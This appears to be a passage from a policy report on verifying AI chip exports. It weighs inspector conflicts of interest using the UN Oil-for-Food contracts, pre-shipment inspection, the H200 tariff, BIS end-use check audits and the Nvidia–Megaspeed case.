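The UN twice chose a company to inspect goods, and the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) found fault with both choices. In 1996 Bureau Veritas made the lowest bid, but a UN steering committee abandoned the tender for undisclosed, broadly political reasons and gave the work to Lloyd's Register, a British company. Lloyd's then raised its daily charge per inspector from $529 to $770, while the UN renewed the company's contract several times without inviting other bids.

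In October 1998 the UN asked 13 companies to bid for a new contract. Six replied.

| Bidder | Six-month cost | Daily rate per inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Cotecna | $4.9 million | $499 |
| Intertek | $5.8 million | $600 |
| Lloyd's Register | $6.7 million | $676 |
| Bureau Veritas | $9.0 million | $910 |
| SGS | $10.3 million | $1,026 |
| Inspectorate | $12.6 million | $1,275 |

Cotecna, a Swiss family company, won the contract because its bid was the lowest. It signed on 31 December, and within days the UN agreed to pay $356,000 more for software and communications equipment, which the invitation to bid had described vaguely. Procurement staff argued that Cotecna was still much cheaper than Intertek, but the UN's internal auditors later concluded that the change was large enough to require a new tender.

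Cotecna's daily rate later rose to $600, the same as Intertek's losing bid, to cover $320,000 of repairs to the inspectors' camps. The auditors estimated that the higher rate brought Cotecna $721,029 more than the repairs cost, and pointed out that a lump sum would have been much cheaper. When the UN invited bids again in 2001, only one other company competed, and Cotecna kept the work by cutting its rate to $520.

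The UN also knew too little about the company. Cotecna had lost large contracts in Nigeria and Pakistan in 1997, and its chief executive, Robert Massey, later described it as "starving" at the time. An inspection company that badly needs one client is poorly placed to tell that client unwelcome things. UN staff never asked Cotecna for the financial statement that their own rules required, and they took no account of a Swiss criminal investigation of Massey over alleged payments to win the Pakistani contract.

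Cotecna also employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no evidence that the father had influenced the award of the contract, but it found that Cotecna hid its payments to the son, which continued until 2004, and that a proper investigation in 1999 would probably have prevented the renewal of the company's contract. The Committee's *Third Interim Report* also describes how Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, solicited a bribe over the contract to inspect oil exports.

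Relying on one company caused a different problem in November 1998, when Lloyd's withdrew its inspectors from Iraq over security fears without telling the UN. Payment required the inspectors' confirmation, so UN officials had to improvise a way to authenticate goods until the inspectors returned a few days later. A chip scheme with only one accredited firm in a country would have the same weakness. If that firm closed its office for a month, sellers waiting for payment would press BIS to waive the inspections.

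### Where the bank's loyalties lay

BNP handled the escrow account for the UN, but its contract also let it serve the companies that bought Iraq's oil. BNP and its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit that financed those purchases, which gave the bank information that the UN lacked. A little-known company would sign for the oil while a large trader supplied the money and asked BNP not to disclose the trader's name. The UN needed to know who the real buyer was, but BNP's private clients wanted to hide it.

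The conflict mattered most between 2000 and 2002, when Iraq demanded illegal surcharges of 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Some of BNP's customers used their accounts at the bank to pay more than $10 million in surcharges. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no evidence that the bank knew of or approved the payments, but concluded that it had failed to investigate despite being in a unique position to do so.

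A bank that released money for chips would also see who was paying, so it could notice unexplained payers like those in the ALX Solutions case sooner than an auditor who counts servers. But if the buyer were also its client, the bank might lose business by reporting those payers.

Inspectors took part in only a small share of the Oil-for-Food fraud. An employee of Saybolt, the Dutch company that inspected oil exports, took a bribe to let traders load extra oil onto a tanker, which they did twice before the tanker's captain alerted the authorities. The Committee did not fully review the work of Lloyd's and Cotecna, but it found no systematic failure by either to meet its contract. Iraq collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, nearly all of it without corrupting an inspector. Better inspectors would have prevented little of this unless the UN had also asked someone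 to check prices and trace payments.

### Pre-shipment inspection and import duties

Inspection companies also helped governments collect taxes. From the 1980s, several developing countries hired firms such as SGS and Cotecna to examine imports before they left the exporting country. Importers often understated the value of their goods to save duty and bribed customs officers to accept the false figure. The inspection firm gave the government a second opinion on what the goods were and what they were worth. Unlike the UN's border inspectors, these firms checked prices, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

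The firms commonly charged a percentage of the shipment's value. Investigators in Pakistan calculated that SGS and Cotecna inspected $15.4 billion of imports between January 1995 and March 1997 and earned $131 million, or about 0.85 percent. At that rate, a firm that raised a false declaration of $100,000 to the true value of $150,000 would earn an extra $425, and with a 20 percent duty the government would collect another $10,000. But the importer could offer the inspector several thousand dollars to leave the declaration alone and still save money.

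A verification firm paid a percentage of the price has an incentive not to correct an overstated price, because the correction would reduce its fee. An importer might, for example, overstate the price to move money out of a country that restricts currency transfers.

Bribery may also have influenced who got the work. In 1998 *The New York Times* described letters in which executives of SGS and Cotecna, then an SGS subsidiary, promised "commissions" totalling 9 percent to offshore companies controlled by the family of Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. Pakistani investigators put the family's gain at $11.8 million. Swiss prosecutors dropped the case against Massey in 2001 without deciding its merits, and the Independent Inquiry Committee took no position on whether the allegations were true.

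Even so, the inspections seem to have raised revenue. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) compared countries' tax collections before and after they adopted inspections. An earlier version of the paper estimated that import duties grew 6 to 8 percentage points a year faster afterwards. Other tax revenue did not change much, so a growing economy or a general tax reform is unlikely to explain the result. But the countries chose when to start, and some may have reformed their customs services at the same time.

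Other researchers found more mixed effects. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, show that inspection can in theory either reduce or increase fraud, because it changes the incentives for importers and customs officers to collude. In their data, fraud fell in the Philippines but rose elsewhere. *Committing to civil service reform* concludes that inspection works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, and that on its own it is more of a fiscal burden than a cure. An inspector's report on chips would also be of little use unless BIS compared it with the licence and acted on any differences.

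Under the WTO Agreement on Preshipment Inspection, in force since 1995, governments that hire inspection firms must ensure that the firms have procedures to avoid conflicts of interest with companies whose shipments they inspect, with related companies and with their own other divisions. The rules exempt the firm's relationship with the government that hires it, so they would not have prevented a firm from pleasing a government that wanted high valuations. A later WTO agreement, on trade facilitation, bars members from requiring these inspections for customs valuation and tariff classification.

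### The 25 percent tariff on H200s

The US government itself benefits financially when a certificate lets an AI chip sale go ahead. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. President Trump raised the share to 25 percent in December, when he approved H200 sales to China. On 14 January 2026, he turned this share into a tariff on imports of chips including the H200 and MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*, 2026). The tariff took effect the next day, along with the rule requiring laboratory testing.

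The testing requirement makes the tariff possible. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, which would normally go straight to China without passing through US customs. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, the government requires the chips to enter the United States for testing, and the import tax applies when they do. An import tariff is also easier to defend in court than a charge on exports, which the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Chips for use in the United States are largely exempt, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the measure as covering chips not intended for American use.

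Trump cites national security as the legal ground for the tariff, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The administration argues that the tariff will encourage companies to make chips in the United States and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* reports that when Trump announced the 25 percent share, he also wrote that it would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Nvidia called the arrangement a thoughtful balance.

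Critics mainly object to the sales themselves. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement infuriated people who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. Jacobs' *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* describes a restriction that had become "a revenue stream for the federal government". This suggests a different objection, that collecting a quarter of the price doesn't make a dangerous sale safer and gives the government less reason to refuse the next application.

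The tariff revenue is large compared with the enforcement budget. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected $600 million in three months, more than the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for all of 2027. The $600 million is probably an upper limit, because the customs value may have been lower than the sale price. It is tiny compared with federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion a year, and BIS officials do not keep the proceeds, so political credit for the income is probably a stronger temptation than the income itself. Nvidia has since stopped these sales, so the revenue has stopped for now.

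The tariff gives the laboratory no direct reason to pass bad chips, since its fee should not depend on the duty. The exporter has more at stake, because the duty on an eight-chip server would be about $66,000 at the $264,108 price in the Shanghai Kezhan shipment. If customs did not refund the duty when a batch failed, the exporter would have more reason to look for a lenient laboratory.

The conflict is more serious when BIS sets the limits. A laboratory in Ohio can measure a chip correctly whether or not the Treasury profits from it, but BIS decides how fast a chip can be and still qualify for case-by-case review. If BIS raised its limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth enough to admit Nvidia's B200, the government would collect duty on a more expensive chip. BIS might have good reasons for this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether revenue had influenced the decision.

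Collecting duty does help verification, because customs needs a declared quantity and value for each shipment and has a financial reason to check them. BIS could compare those figures with its licences, which would help enforce the limit on how many chips may go to China.

### Loans secured on chips

Cloud companies also borrow against their chips. A lender wants to know that the chips exist and work, that the borrower owns them, and that no other lender has a claim on them. An inspector may therefore have to certify a site before the lender pays out.

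Suppose the buyer in the Malaysian example paid $500,000 for each server and a lender advanced 60 percent of the price. A certificate for 1,000 servers instead of the 960 that arrived would bring the buyer an extra $12 million, enough to pay for a large bribe or 40 good replicas. A borrower could also pledge the same servers to two lenders. An inspector could expose this by recording every chip's identity through attestation, if the lenders compared their lists.

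A lender's inspector can be accurate and still miss what BIS cares about. If an inspector had visited Shanghai and found the Gigabyte rack that secured the 96 million yuan loan, the finding would have reassured the lender and also proved diversion. The lender might prefer not to ask how the rack got there, because reporting the borrower after lending the money could lead the authorities to seize the lender's collateral.

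Lenders can still help because they need records that last as long as the loan, such as the serial number in the Shanghai filing. A loan agreement might require an inventory every month for several years, which is more often than BIS is likely to send anyone. But a lender mainly wants its money back. A borrower that sold its servers in China for twice what it had paid could repay the loan early, and the lender would have little reason to look for the missing servers.

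### Separating the certificate from the payment

The easiest improvement is for the bank to pay for each server as an inspector confirms its serial number. The seller of the 1,000 servers would then receive money for 960 immediately and wait only for the other 40. An honest seller would have no reason to press for a certificate covering servers that are still at an airport. This would not deter a seller that was helping to divert the 40, so the inspector would still have to ask the carrier where they were.

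The verifier should send its report to the bank and BIS at the same time, even when the goods fail inspection. The UN's direct confirmation to its bank stopped suppliers from altering the result. Sending it to BIS too would stop a seller from hiding a bad report and hiring another inspector. The report should list what the verifier examined, so that the bank doesn't treat a count of servers as approval of the buyer or the price. Someone else can compare the price with the manufacturer's usual charge.

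The verifier's fee should be the same whether the goods pass or fail, and should not depend on their value or the size of a loan. Assigning verifiers at random and pooling their fees would further reduce the pressure to pass goods. Cotecna's contract also suggests repaying unusual costs once instead of raising the daily rate, and inviting new bids when the work changes substantially. BIS should have a second firm ready in each country so that a withdrawal like Lloyd's doesn't stop payments.

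The escrow bank needs rules too. BIS could reject any bank that also finances the buyer, or require the bank to disclose who is really paying. Rejecting all such banks might leave few to choose from, because the largest banks have so many clients. Disclosure alone would have told the UN which traders were behind the little-known companies buying Iraq's oil.

Holding back part of the price would address chips that disappear after delivery. In the Malaysian example, the bank could keep 10 percent of the $500 million price, or $50 million, until a different auditor found the servers still in place six months later. The seller would have a strong reason to investigate the buyer before the sale, but it would also bear the risk of the buyer's misconduct and might charge more for it. A determined smuggler could compensate the seller, since the profit on a server bought for $500,000 and resold in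 China for $1 million would easily cover the $50,000 held back on it. The holdback would therefore work better against careless sellers than against dishonest ones.

For H200s, the government could allow qualified laboratories to test chips in Taiwan, so that testing no longer incurred the tariff. BIS would lose the convenience of US laboratories, and the government would lose the tariff revenue unless it found another lawful way to charge. If testing stayed in the United States, the government could replace its share of each sale with a fixed fee for each licence application, whether or not BIS approved it. The fee could cover the cost of reviewing the application and repeating some of the laboratory tests.

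## Should the checks be done by private auditors, governments or the manufacturer?

Under the arrangements described so far, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would select the auditors, repeat some of their visits and act on their reports. It could instead inspect the chips itself, as it already does for a small share of exports, or leave the work to Nvidia, which has visited customers' data centres in Southeast Asia. Private auditors of AI chips have almost no track record to compare with those of BIS and Nvidia.

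### End-use checks by BIS

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in its May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, divides an end-use check into five steps:

1. Targeting: a specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes checks to a supervisor.
2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the visiting officer arranges a date through the US embassy.
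3. Inspection: an export control officer posted abroad, or an agent sent from the United States, visits the recipient, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. Documentation: the specialist records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides on it.
5. Reporting: if the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, so that its future licence applications get closer screening.

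The supervisor chooses one of three ratings. The table includes the results of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The recipient is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | 544 (80%) | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | 38 (6%) | Watch list and an investigative lead |
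| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 (14%) | Watch list and possibly the Unverified List, a published list of companies that BIS could not confirm as genuine |

BIS points out that almost 20 percent of these checks had a result other than favourable, which it takes as proof that the checks work. But in most of those cases the officer couldn't finish the check. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 checks, or about one in 18, and BIS had picked the companies because they seemed risky. The checks are still useful, because officers would probably not have found those signs without visiting the companies.

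BIS handled the results less well than the visits. The auditors read 157 case files and found that 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the site. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of them, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors therefore often decided ratings from a summary. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks never produced an investigative lead. For the 94 unverified checks, specialists put 26 companies on the watch list promptly, took more than a year to add 23, and left 15 off. In one case the company did not answer the officer and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to go. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

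The weak targeting described earlier was already a problem in 2020, when the inspector general reported that specialists chose checks in different ways. BIS responded by writing guides, but in 2026 the auditors found that these explained how to enter data, not how to choose shipments to check. Specialists still searched millions of shipping records by hand, which one senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

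In June 2026, a second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found similar problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. Of 642 checks on goods already shipped, 99 were still open in the case system, including the 23 that officers never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, nobody had put the Chinese companies on the watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the system can't send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the conclusion that it had done too little to enforce controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

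The auditors counted 2,988 checks over fiscal years 2022 and 2023, which supports the usual figure of about 1,500 a year. BIS told them that it then had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten foreign locations, plus two agents who travelled from the United States to other countries. If the 11 officers had done every check, each would have made about 136 a year, or one every 1.6 working days, including travel and paperwork. The 30-server visit costed earlier takes about two days without a flight. At BIS's pace, an officer can meet the recipient and see whether the goods seem to be there, but can't open a proper sample of servers at a large site.

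Grunewald's figure of one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia may be going out of date. Congress has recently given BIS money specifically to hire export control officers and fill gaps in coverage, though the inspector general's report does not list their number or locations. BIS refused a recommendation to estimate how many risky shipments it should check. It argued that the number depends on changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that a target would tempt officers to rush checks. Both concerns are reasonable, but without an estimate Congress can't know how many officers to pay for.

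The best argument for government inspectors is that they can act on what they find. BIS has special agents, and the Commerce and Justice departments say 17 defendants were charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia knows which chips it made, can check their signatures and can stop supplying a customer without going to court. It could also pay for thousands of visits with one day's revenue. Its dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, are the main public test of how well a manufacturer checks its own customers.

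Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, which it placed in Malaysia and Indonesia. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a *New York Times* report, describes the first check, a visit by a BIS official to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024. Some of the chips were still in their original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might send them elsewhere after the inspection. They had no firm proof of diversion, so they passed their concerns to Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

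MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on the investigation. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, and BIS agents checked the company in person with Singaporean officers and interviewed Megaspeed executive Alice Huang.

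Nvidia's staff also visited 12 facilities belonging to eight companies in three countries, and Nvidia sent the inventories to BIS, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

The gap that Bloomberg found in the trade records was about 50,000 chips, which Nvidia's hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia replied in December that it had since checked more Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it wouldn't say how many chips it had counted. Two of the eight data-centre operators told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware, though they could have been mistaken or might have known the equipment under another company's name. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

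These inventories could not reveal a warehouse that nobody had mentioned. To find the gap, Nvidia needed a total of its partners' sales, which it was better placed than Bloomberg to collect.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, nevertheless described the check as complete, telling Bloomberg in October 2026, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.) Nvidia also said an investigation the year before had "debunked" the allegations.

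Huang was more cautious under oath. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating it. He also said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after it blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

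The testimony makes the October statement hard to accept as it stands, although Megaspeed may have let Nvidia in later, in which case the refusals and a full count could both be true. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said he had learned the details behind Teter's decision only that week. By his own account, he had therefore vouched for the count without knowing the details of why Nvidia had stopped selling to the customer. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, telling him that he must have counted "with his eyes closed". An outside auditor's certificate would at least have listed the sites the auditor visited and those it could not enter.

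It is also unclear how much the no-sell list achieved. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put it on the list. The sales may have gone through server builders or filled older orders. Nvidia said at the time that it had asked the US government whether it had to stop doing business with Megaspeed and was told it did not. Huang told senators that chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". That is probably true of many of them, but it is also a reason not to rely on Nvidia alone, because Nvidia knows less about where the chips are after each resale.

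After hearing Teter's testimony, Representative Brian Mast said that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a company that made video-game chips (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Nvidia has since formed an export control committee.

The case also reflects badly on the government. Bloomberg's sources said that Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask about the investigation. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and could not mention Megaspeed in outside messages. The Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work late that year. It is unclear whether Teter asked for any of this, and a pause is not unusual when prosecutors take over a case. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

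The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about 26 months after the first visit. Megaspeed now needs a licence to receive US exports, which BIS will probably refuse. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand went on the list with it. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

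Neither the listing nor the discovery of the Gigabyte rack in a Shanghai loan filing proves that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg could not establish whether Megaspeed had diverted the rack (Thomas, 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*).

Some of the most useful evidence about Megaspeed came from records that inspectors don't collect on site. In 2024, Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security. Even a perfect count of Speedmatrix's servers would not have revealed the lender. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Apex is also on the blacklist and that Alibaba denies Apex ever diverted chips.

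### Accredited private auditors

Onni Aarne and Grunewald would leave BIS in charge but have private firms make most of the visits. An accredited firm would have to follow its approved audit plan and report any evidence of a possible violation to BIS.

The duty to report makes this different from an ordinary commercial audit, where the client can keep the findings private. But a firm that must report only evidence of a violation could leave out a locked room or a missing log. BIS would do better to require a report on every visit, including any checks the auditor could not finish. If the reports used BIS's own three ratings, it could compare private results with those of its officers.

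Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply for accreditation. Nvidia could bring better tools than an accounting firm, but the Megaspeed case is a good reason not to let it audit its own customers. A server builder that has never sold to the site might be acceptable, although it might have an incentive to find fault with a competitor's customer.

The proposal's main attraction is that it would save government staff. If each visit took two people four days, the 840 visits a year would occupy about 30 full-time inspectors, nearly three times the number of officers BIS had abroad in 2023. Private firms would have to find those inspectors. BIS would still need 12 to 20 people to run the programme and repeat a fifth of the visits, so it would save fewer staff than the headline estimate suggests.

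BIS would also need staff to act on the reports. If 5 percent of visits turned up an unexplained discrepancy, 840 visits a year would produce 42 cases. Over two years when its own specialists chose the targets, BIS opened no lead for seven of 38 unfavourable checks. Some of the money spent on more inspections would be wasted if the results waited in the same case system.

No AI chip auditor has worked under such a scheme, so auditors have no record to compare with those of BIS and Nvidia. The Super Micro case suggests that both private and government inspectors could be deceived, since prosecutors have not said that either the company's auditors or Commerce Department officers noticed the alleged replicas.

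The nearest institutional precedent is BIS's Validated End User programme, which began in 2007. BIS vetted a company once and then let exporters send it agreed items without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company kept records, filed reports and let US officials review its site. Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China had this status until BIS moved to revoke it in 2025. BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024, with the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports mentioned earlier, and abolished that version in the November 2026 rule.

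Grunewald argues that BIS already knows how to run an auditor scheme because the programme required it to vet applicants, read periodic reports, coordinate site visits and withdraw approvals. This is fair for the paperwork, but BIS did it for a small group of companies that each reported on itself. Under an auditor scheme, BIS would also have to supervise the auditors, in many more buildings. The data-centre version of the programme seems to have ended without leaving a public record of inspections, so it can't show whether BIS would have caught a false log.

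The programme's more useful lesson is that companies seeking the status had to agree to visits before they received anything. BIS could require the same of chip importers, whoever does the inspecting.

### Permission to enter

US export rules apply to chips in a data centre in Johor or Shenzhen, but BIS officers have no right to enter it, because they can't use police powers in another country without its consent. The second step of an end-use check therefore involves the embassy and the host government.

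| Inspector | In Southeast Asia | In China |
|---|---|---|
| BIS officer | Enters with the host government's cooperation, sometimes with local police | Enters on visits arranged with the Chinese commerce ministry |
| Private auditor | Enters by contract with the chips' owner and the building's operator | May enter by contract, but could need official approval to report to BIS |
| Nvidia | Enters like an auditor, and can threaten to stop supplying the customer | Depends on the customer, under regulators who are wary of tracking |

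Singapore and Malaysia have both allowed US checks. Singaporean officers joined BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, giving it legal force that the Americans lacked. A BIS official entered the Malaysian data centre in 2024. Neither visit shows that the US has a standing right to inspect, and Singapore still decides for itself what to pursue. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed would continue, although the company says it had ended without action against it. Less is public about the terms on which Indonesia and Thailand admit US officers.

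A private firm would probably get into most Southeast Asian sites more easily than a government officer, because it needs only an invitation. Nvidia's staff reached 12 facilities in three countries this way. But a site can refuse to invite an auditor, as Megaspeed showed, and the chips' owner often does not own the building. An auditor of Megaspeed would have needed the cooperation of eight landlords. The simplest remedy is for BIS to make the right of entry a licence condition and require the importer to get the landlord's signature before the chips arrive. A refusal would then break the licence, and BIS could act on it without proving diversion.

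Host governments might object to a private firm that effectively works for BIS. They could ask it to register, restrict its auditors' visas or insist on sending an official along. Sharing the audit results with them would make the arrangement easier to accept. Malaysia's trade minister has already asked Nvidia for its customer records, so he would presumably welcome a copy of each audit in his country. However, an official might warn the site, which is another reason for auditors to choose which servers to check after they arrive.

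US end-use checks are harder to carry out in China. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials accompany the American officer, so the ministry can delay a visit or decline to arrange it. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would start moving a company onto the Unverified List if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, and onto the Entity List after another 60 days.

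The pressure may have worked. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the following year, which began a week before the announcement. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that year, so the new policy can't explain the whole increase. Still, the episode suggests that Beijing admits inspectors when Chinese companies would otherwise lose their supplies. The threat is weaker for AI chips, because China itself has discouraged companies from buying H200s.

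Private firms are unlikely to do better in China. SGS, Bureau Veritas and other inspection companies do a lot of business there, and a Chinese importer could easily hire one to count its servers, but the inspector might not be able to report the results to BIS legally. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS could hardly deny being such a body, since it corrected the inspector general's draft to make clear that it "conducts" law-enforcement actions. An accredited auditor with a duty to report to BIS could therefore have to break either its accreditation terms or Chinese law, and its local employees would run the greater risk.

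Nvidia would face similar suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers proposed location tracking for AI chips. A Chinese customer that installed Fleet Intelligence to satisfy BIS might have to explain itself to the same regulator.

### Can any inspection inside China be trusted?

Brent Carlson and Michael Huneke's warning about audits in China can be extended to all inspections there, whoever carries them out. The argument is that the state decides who gets in and when, employees can't speak freely, and the authorities may want the chips to reach the users the inspector is looking for. Better training or higher fees would not change these conditions.

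However, inspections in China do sometimes go badly for the company. The 13 Chinese checks that BIS specialists failed to follow up had unsatisfactory results, so officers had been able to recognise a problem or at least report that they couldn't finish the check. If a buyer can't or won't produce 100 servers, BIS has a reason to stop the next shipment, even if it never learns where the servers went.

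The sceptics are right that a clean result from a visit the host has arranged gives little assurance that there was no violation, though such a visit can reveal one. For chips licensed for China, BIS also needs to know how they are used, which an inspector would have trouble establishing even in a country that welcomed the visit. BIS should therefore decide on a Chinese licence as if nobody will be able to verify the use afterwards. If that would make the sale too dangerous, BIS should refuse the licence even if audits are promised.

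In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the main question is usually whether the chips have left. An inspector can check this on a given day, and timed replies can show it between visits, without the host government having to vouch for anyone.

### Dividing the work

BIS can divide the checks among manufacturers, private auditors and its own officers. Nvidia and the server builders should hand over the serial numbers, sales records and signed replies, because nobody else has them, but they should not certify that a customer is honest. Private auditors could make the routine visits in Southeast Asia, where they can get in and BIS has too few officers. BIS should choose the sites and the auditors, repeat some of their visits, and keep its own officers for the buyers it already suspects, since those cases may need the local police.

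Another government body should also check BIS, because BIS answers to an administration that receives a share of some chip sales, and its staff reportedly lost the freedom to pursue one of Nvidia's customers. An accredited auditor could send each report to the inspector general as well as to BIS, which would make bad results harder to ignore. Congress could require BIS to publish the number of visits, refusals and unresolved cases each year without naming the sites.

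In Megaspeed's case, this division of work would have meant comparing the sales totals from Nvidia's partners with the landlords' own lists in September 2024, when the official saw the boxes. An auditor could have returned a few weeks later to check whether the boxes were still there. If Megaspeed had refused the visit, BIS would have learned of it that day, nine months before Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list.
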